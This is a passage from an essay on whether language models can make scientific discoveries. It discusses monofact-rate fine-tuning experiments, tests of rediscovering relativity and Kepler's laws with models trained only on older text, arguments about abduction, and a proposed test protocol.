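Training sets with more monofacts also tend to be more varied. A training set of 10,000 examples covers 10,000 sets of elements if all the examples are monofacts, but at most 5,000 if none are. Broader coverage could well help by itself, especially since 72.3% of the test materials had sets of elements missing from training. Diverse sampling also helped the program-writing models of Voigt and colleagues.

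Uzunoglu and colleagues checked this by varying the monofact rate from 0 to 0.4 while always using 10,000 examples from 5,000 sets of elements. Success still rose, so the number of different sets cannot be the whole explanation. But the way the examples were spread across the sets also changed. At a rate of 0, every set had two examples. At 0.4, 4,000 sets had one example and the other 1,000 had six each. A model may learn more about how a set of elements combines from six formulas than from two, so the gain could have come from the sets seen six times rather than those seen once.

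Uzunoglu and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Success rose with the monofact rate at all three settings, and higher effort raised scores overall.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested whether discoveries and false statements increase together. On held-out materials from the November 2024 database, both rose with the monofact rate, as the theory predicts. But on the later materials, 98 to 99% of the model's answers were already outside its training data at every monofact rate, and more monofacts led to more right answers and fewer wrong ones. They attribute this to distribution shift, since the mix of elements in the later materials differed from the training mix about 13 times as much as the held-out mix did. Their theorem covers only the distribution that produced the training data, so it does not explain the main result on new materials.

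The experiments also depart from the theorem, because the Good–Turing estimate requires a random sample and Uzunoglu and colleagues chose examples to reach each monofact rate. If the naturalist kept one moth of each species and released the rest, every moth in the collection would be the only one of its kind there, but species not yet caught would be no more common in the wild. The experiments are better evidence that the selection of data affects how much models learn than that the missing mass controls discovery.

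### Repeated passes and other fields

The benefit of a higher monofact rate disappeared when gpt-oss-20b made three or five passes over the second-stage materials data instead of one. Extra passes helped at low monofact rates and hurt at high ones, so success was roughly the same at all rates. Calibration error now rose with the monofact rate, which fits the theory because a larger error lowers the floor. A simpler explanation is that extra passes give the model more opportunity to memorise each example. Either way, this is some evidence that the repetition Miao and Kearns used to reduce false statements can also reduce discoveries.

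Repeating training data can sometimes help, though. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model averaged 39% on reasoning benchmarks after 32 passes over 1,600 worked solutions, compared with 17% after one pass over 51,200. But in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), extra passes did not reliably improve performance on the task and made models worse at following general instructions. The best number of passes probably depends on whether the model is learning a way of working or a broad range of facts.

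Models fine-tuned only on DNA did much worse on materials, and the monofact rate of the DNA data made no difference. When Uzunoglu and colleagues mixed 4,000 DNA examples with 4,000 materials examples, success on materials generally rose with the monofact rate of the DNA data, though not at every step. At the highest rate, it was slightly higher than after training on materials alone. The mixed training set was twice as large, which could explain that small advantage but not the upward trend.

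### How new were the new materials?

A formula that is new to the database may already have been public. According to Materials Project's *Database Versions*, most of the materials added between the two versions came from GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts stable crystals. Merchant and Cubuk's *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* announced the release of 380,000 of GNoME's predictions in November 2023, before both models' knowledge cutoffs. Materials Project also withdrew all its ytterbium compounds in 2023 and added 1,073 recalculated ytterbium materials in February 2025, so any restored compounds would look new in a comparison of the two versions. Uzunoglu and colleagues don't report how many of their test materials belong to either group.

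Leaked formulas are unlikely to explain the trend, because they would have been equally available to the models at every monofact rate. Before fine-tuning, both models also assigned lower probability to descriptions of the test materials than to those of the training materials. The origin of the test materials matters more to whether a match counts as a "discovery". Matching a GNoME entry usually means reproducing another program's prediction, since laboratories had made only 736 of its crystals by the time GNoME was announced.

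### From formulas to theories

These experiments changed only the fine-tuning data. A set of elements that appears once in that data may have appeared many times in pretraining, so nobody knows the models' overall monofact rate. Uzunoglu and colleagues leave open whether the effect of monofacts in one stage of training lasts through later stages. Their results therefore don't show that developers should choose pretraining text with more monofacts.

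Requiring an exact match makes the scoring objective but strict. A different formula with all the requested properties counts as wrong, so the models may have proposed useful materials that received no credit.

Both tasks are also more constrained than developing a theory. The prompt supplies the elements or the DNA sequence, and the model chooses from possibilities that a computer could list. For instance, there are only 600 ways to replace one letter in a 200-letter sequence. As in *NewtonBench*, the model doesn't have to work out which quantities matter.

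The mathematics is similarly limited, because a statement counts as true only if the sources of the training data could have produced it. A discovery is therefore something those sources contain but the sample happened to miss. A theory that none of the sources would have stated is outside the support of the training distribution, and the number of monofacts can't be used to estimate how likely a model is to find it.

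## What would success or failure at rediscovery prove?

No vintage model has produced a major theory that its sources lacked. That says little so far, because small models trained on scanned text would probably have failed anyway. How far a result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was on each view of the matter:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true / chance of the result if it is false)

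A small vintage model's failure might hardly change the odds that language models can make major discoveries from text alone. Suppose the model would pass a test 2% of the time if that claim is true, and 1% of the time if it is false, because of a leak or a lenient judge. A failure then multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. If a stronger model would pass 60% of the time if the claim is true, and still 1% of the time if it is false, a failure would cut the odds by more than half and a pass would multiply them by 60.

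### When a failure means something

GPT-1900, the model from Machina Mirabilis, may have been too small to find the theories Hla hoped for. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* raises the same possibility about Vafa and colleagues' orbit model, which has about four orders of magnitude fewer parameters than the largest language models.

Testers could check whether a model failed because it was too small by training a second model on text that includes the answer. Both models would have the same design and be trained on the same old books, scanning errors included, but the second model's training text would also include a few hundred documents explaining, say, special relativity. To save money, developers could train one model most of the way, copy it and finish the two copies on nearly identical text. Testers would then give both models problems that apply the theory to a new case,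 because the second model might be able to recite the theory without being able to use it.

| Model without the theory | Twin with the theory | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The models are too weak or the text is too damaged |
| Fails | Succeeds | A model of this size can use the theory but did not find it |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | A discovery, a leak or a very helpful prompt |
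| Succeeds | Fails | Luck or bad grading |

If only the twin succeeds, the other model's size could still be part of the reason it failed, since using a theory is easier than inventing one. Testers would therefore need to train pairs of models at several sizes. If the twin's lead shrinks as the models grow, size was a large part of the problem.

Talkie's modern twin can't serve this purpose because its whole training corpus is different. Sindlinger and colleagues trained suitable pairs of models for grammar and simple facts, but nobody appears to have trained such a pair for a scientific discovery.

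Failure to rediscover general relativity would also be weak evidence that a model lacks ordinary human ability. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports Elon Musk's objection that Hassabis has described a test for superintelligence, since Einstein was a rare exception. Nearly every physicist of 1911 had access to the same literature as Einstein and did not find the theory.

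### Ways to pass without a discovery

If leaks, leading prompts and lenient judges would let a model that can't discover anything pass 20% of the time, a pass by the stronger model only triples the odds that it can make discoveries.

A prompt can contain most of the answer. According to *Can AI Achieve "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthroughs?*, Hla gave GPT-1900 Einstein's closed-lift thought experiment, so the model's answer about gravity and acceleration was close to a restatement of the question.

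On the photoelectric effect, the same model wrote that light breaks up into a great many separate pulses. A judge who knows about photons can easily read them into that phrase. But graders can also be too harsh. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere audited 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found real physics errors in only 12, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, but the physicists at first marked several of its correct answers as wrong, then found the mistakes in their own solutions, according to the Russian news report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026).

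Repeated sampling is another way to get a pass. If a model states the right idea in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 independent attempts. Publishing only the best answer can therefore make a rare accident look like an insight. If 100 attempts all fail, we can rule out a success rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, but we can't rule out a rate of one in a thousand.

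Some discoveries were also only a small advance on existing work. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, traces the history of relativity in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). Before 1905, Henri Poincaré already had the variable that Einstein would call time, but treated it as fictitious. In 1913 Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann wrote down a quantity nearly identical to the one in the final equations of general relativity, then rejected it because of a mistaken assumption. By late 1915 the mathematician David Hilbert was racing Einstein to find those equations. A model trained on everything written up to the summer of 1915 would need only a short step to finish general relativity, whereas one trained on text up to 1904 would need several long ones.

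### Kepler's ellipses as a cleaner target

A rediscovery of relativity is hard to grade fairly, and the theory depends on decades of argument about light, ether and geometry. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Pavel Panchekha, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, chose Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses, because its discovery depended almost entirely on data. Kepler worked from Tycho Brahe's existing observations, so a tester can supply everything Kepler used without having to pick out the important experiments.

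Panchekha simulated two planets with orbits like those of Earth and Mars. He recorded about 15,000 observations of the directions of the Sun, the outer planet and a pole star as seen from the inner planet over 30 years, with roughly ten times the precision of Brahe's. Because any current model knows Kepler's laws, he removed the labels and told ChatGPT Pro that the numbers came from three probes in a "nanocircuit" experiment. He also told it that the underlying pattern was extremely simple and almost geometrical.

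The model worked for 67 minutes. It recognised the numbers as angles and found the yearly cycle. It also tried describing the outer planet's motion as a sum of two circles, which amounts to a Sun-centred system with circular orbits. It did not go on to find elliptical orbits, and its final answer hardly mentioned the planet. When Panchekha gave it the solution, it spent another 41 minutes on the data and concluded that the data supported the solution.

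Panchekha thought the model was "shockingly close" when it noticed a pattern that repeated every 2.1 years, which he took for the length of the outer planet's orbit. Kepler had compared observations one Martian year apart, when Mars is back in the same place but the Earth is not. The real Mars takes 1.88 years to go round the Sun and 2.14 years to line up again with the Sun and the Earth. If the simulated orbits were similar, the model had probably found the second interval, which doesn't allow Kepler's comparison, and Panchekha had probably credited it with an insight it didn't have.

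A single run with one model is weak evidence. Panchekha also suspects that the task was too hard because the model, unlike Kepler, wasn't told that the numbers were directions in the sky. One remedy would be to tell the model this but simulate a force under which orbits are not ellipses. A model that recited Kepler's laws would then fail, as it would in *NewtonBench*. The tester could easily grade a proposed law by checking whether it predicts positions the model hasn't seen.

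Ellipses describe orbits but don't explain them. Rediscovering them would show only that a model can find a law in data, and Hassabis wants to test for more than that.

### The argument that models cannot jump

Zahavy thinks language models can't propose new axioms. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's classification of reasoning, in which deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something surprising. In Zahavy's view, models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but can't make the abductive "jump" from experience to axioms.

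Zahavy's evidence is general relativity. When Einstein began, Newton's law of gravity fitted almost all observations. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to acceleration is proportional to the pull of gravity on it, and astronomers blamed the oddity in Mercury's orbit on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. He argues that induction could not have led to a new theory, because a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction could not have either, because it starts from axioms and cannot supply new ones. Zahavy concludes that Einstein got his starting principle by imagining what a falling person would feel, and that a model trained on text has nothing comparable. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act and see what happens.

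He also concedes that a modern model given Einstein's assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. This makes his argument easier to test. If he is right, a model limited to earlier text should fail to find the principle, however large the model is, but should do much of the derivation once given it.

The step about prediction errors is less convincing for language models than for a program that fits orbits. A language model learns from what physicists wrote, and they wrote a great deal about the conflict between Newton's instant action at a distance and the newer theory of electromagnetic fields. Zahavy accepts that a model might notice such a contradiction but doubts that it could choose the right resolution.

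*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) collects several replies that question the role of the body. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations mostly by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. This shows that the equations can be reached without imagining falling, but a model with a 1911 cutoff couldn't take the same route because quantum field theory didn't exist yet. Michael Farmer argues that some abduction consists of recognising that two separately developed structures are the same. Einstein's principle may be an example, since it treats two kinds of mass as the same, and recognising this doesn't seem to require a body.

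Balani and Panda add the case of Planck, who arrived at the idea that energy comes in fixed amounts without imagining any physical sensation. His case counts against the need for a body, but it is a poor example of discovery without data. Balani and Panda say that he was trying to avoid a classical prediction of infinite radiation and had no data that pointed to his idea, but he already had a formula that fitted new measurements and was looking for a way to justify it.

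Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested part of the dispute experimentally in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*. In their simplest puzzle, a model has to fill in a hidden set between an input and an output. An operation on the set must leave the element reached from the input in place and undo itself when applied twice. The simplest answer is a set with one element. The test then also requires the operation to move something and limits the set to three elements. The set must now have exactly three elements, one that stays in place and two that swap.

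Shi and colleagues gave 14 models puzzles of this type, with and without the extra rules. In 13,300 answers under the rules, the models gave the excluded simple answer once. Three commercial models nearly always gave the simple answer when nothing ruled it out, but got 159 of 162 puzzles right in the main set once the rules applied. So models can abandon a default answer when the question excludes it. Shi and colleagues say Einstein's position was different, because nobody had told him which assumption to give up or what form the answer would take. Their test resembles a rediscovery prompt that already lists the faulty assumption.

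They also found that many failures came from limits on how much the models could write. When they let four models write up to 18,000 tokens, correct answers to the main set rose from 177 to 353 out of 432. GPT-1900 would have reached its limit long before 18,000 tokens.

According to Balani and Panda, Luciano Floridi and colleagues also worry that a model's explanations may only look like abduction because its training text is full of explanations that people worked out. Withholding an explanation from the training text directly tests this, at least for that explanation. If it is truly absent and the model still produces it from the evidence, the model can't have copied a finished explanation.

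### Principles and unwritten knowledge

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* attributes the problem to the direction AI research has taken. It describes physics as progressing from predicting patterns, to laws such as Kepler's, to theories built on principles. AI for physics began with programs that searched for equations, but its best-known recent successes are systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and GraphCast, which predicts the weather. These systems are very accurate but don't supply a theory. The paper divides discoveries into new solutions or predictions, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks, and finds no AI discovery of the last kind in physics.

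The paper attributes the trend to incentives and practical choices, so the trend is better evidence about what people have built than about what models could do. More specifically, the paper claims that good judgment is scarcer than new ideas. Top physicists have a feeling for which odd idea deserves years of work, but they rarely write down how they decide, so a model has little to learn from. Training also pushes models towards the consensus of a field, which a revolutionary theory contradicts.

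*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the point about missing knowledge to laboratory work. Journals publish conclusions but mostly leave out failed experiments, unreliable recipes and the experience chemists use to recognise when a result looks too clean. The paper cites a 2016 study in which a program trained on unpublished failures chose better conditions for making new crystals than experienced chemists did. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues also asked 12 leading models to propose hypotheses in two sciences, and the proposals tended to be similar.

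If this is right, a vintage model may fail because its books lack something that every working scientist of the time knew. The problem should be worst for discoveries made in the laboratory. It matters less for a theory whose evidence was already in print, and least for a result like Kepler's law, where the evidence was a table of numbers. Bisht and colleagues trace part of the loss of variety to training on human preferences, which is another reason to test the base model as well as the conversational one.

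### Open problems as a rival test

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed by other polynomials. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind system solved nine more of Erdős's problems, two of which had been open for 56 years. Nobody had the answers before, so no training text contained them, which rules out memorised answers more firmly than any filter or cutoff can.

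These results make withheld-knowledge tests largely unnecessary for finding out whether AI can discover something that nobody knew. But the results don't show how far the models went beyond what they had read. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* notes that the unit distance disproof combined techniques from two fields of mathematics. Sendhil Mullainathan, quoted in *Can AI Achieve "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthroughs?*, calls the disproof a real conceptual advance that introduced small new abstractions, but says it still brought together ideas from the existing literature.

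The same is true of most human proofs, so this is no reason to think less of the result. But it leaves open which ingredients the model needed. If an earlier paper had already suggested using one field's technique on a similar problem, the model had little left to work out. Researchers could find out with a withheld-knowledge test, in which they remove that paper, or the whole technique, from the training text and set the solved problem again.

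Open problems also have a selection effect, because the public hears about the ones a model solves but seldom learns how many it tried, so outsiders can't estimate its success rate. People also chose the problems. A Greek writer quoted by NewsNowGR compares this to AI finding a needle in a haystack after someone else has built the haystack and pointed to the right spot.

Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, also distinguishes finding a counterexample from building a theory that reorganises a subject. By 1824 Niels Abel had shown that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Some of these equations can still be solved, but mathematicians could not explain which ones from examples alone. Évariste Galois explained it by inventing the theory of groups. Gangloff observed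 in August 2026 that the headline results of AI in mathematics were nearly all constructions or counterexamples. A proof of a general statement doesn't fit that pattern, but it need not contain a new organising idea comparable to groups.

Physics has the additional problem that a proof doesn't settle whether a theory describes nature. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) illustrates this with general relativity. The theory correctly gave the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds per century, but astronomers already knew that figure. It earned more trust in 1919, when eclipse observations confirmed that the Sun bends starlight by twice the Newtonian amount. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted 83 pages on an approach to quantum gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. IO+ reports reactions ranging from praise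 to "publicity stunt". No experiment can yet decide between the approach and its rivals.

An advantage of rediscovery is that testers can quickly check a model's predictions against existing measurements. For example, if a model with a cutoff of 1911 proposes a theory of gravity, they can ask it how much the Sun bends starlight.

As a middle course, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in March 2025 testing models on a recent discovery that they shouldn't yet know about, to see whether they start to ask the right questions. Epoch AI's test with a new training method was close to this, and it also showed how soon the next models learn the answer.

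### A test both sides could accept

Leslie (2026), in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, complains that disputes over what AI can do turn into disputes over definitions. Sceptics respond to each success by saying that they meant something else by reasoning, and enthusiasts respond to each gap by saying "not yet". The two sides would therefore have to agree on the terms before anyone runs the model. Bisht and colleagues propose a central register for hypotheses produced by AI, and such a register could hold the test plan too. For a model whose text ends in 1904, the plan might look like this:

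1. Set four targets of increasing difficulty. Einstein's 1905 account of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in water, follows from the existing theory of heat. Special relativity requires a new principle, though others were close to it. The equivalence of gravity and acceleration came in 1907, and the equations of general relativity took eight more years.
2. Write a fixed series of prompts for each target. The first mixes the relevant observations with others from the period that led nowhere. Later prompts give only the relevant observations, then say that they contradict classical physics, then list the suspect assumptions, and finally supply the new principle. The score is the amount of help the model needs.
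3. Include decoys for which the old theory is right. An unseen planet, Neptune, explained the irregular orbit of Uranus, but no planet explained Mercury's. Testers can simulate both situations with invented solar systems. A model that has only learned to reject classical physics will then get half of them wrong.
4. Allow 100 attempts per prompt, all with the same generous length limit, and publish the share that succeed. The model must also choose one answer to submit without knowing which are right. This tests the judgment that *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* considers the scarce skill.
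5. Have physicists grade the answers without knowing where they came from. Mix in answers from the twin and theories that failed, such as the one that Einstein and Grossmann published in 1913, all rewritten in the same style. If the failed theories pass, the standard is too low.
6. Check numerical predictions wherever possible, preferably ones that the training text can't supply. Mercury's orbit is a poor choice because Paul Gerber published a formula in 1898 that gives the right figure for the wrong reasons. The bending of starlight is safer.
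7. Repeat everything with the twin and at three or more model sizes.

Each side would also write down its prediction. Zahavy should predict that models of every size need to be given the new principle, even when their twins can use the theory easily. His critics should predict that larger models need less help.
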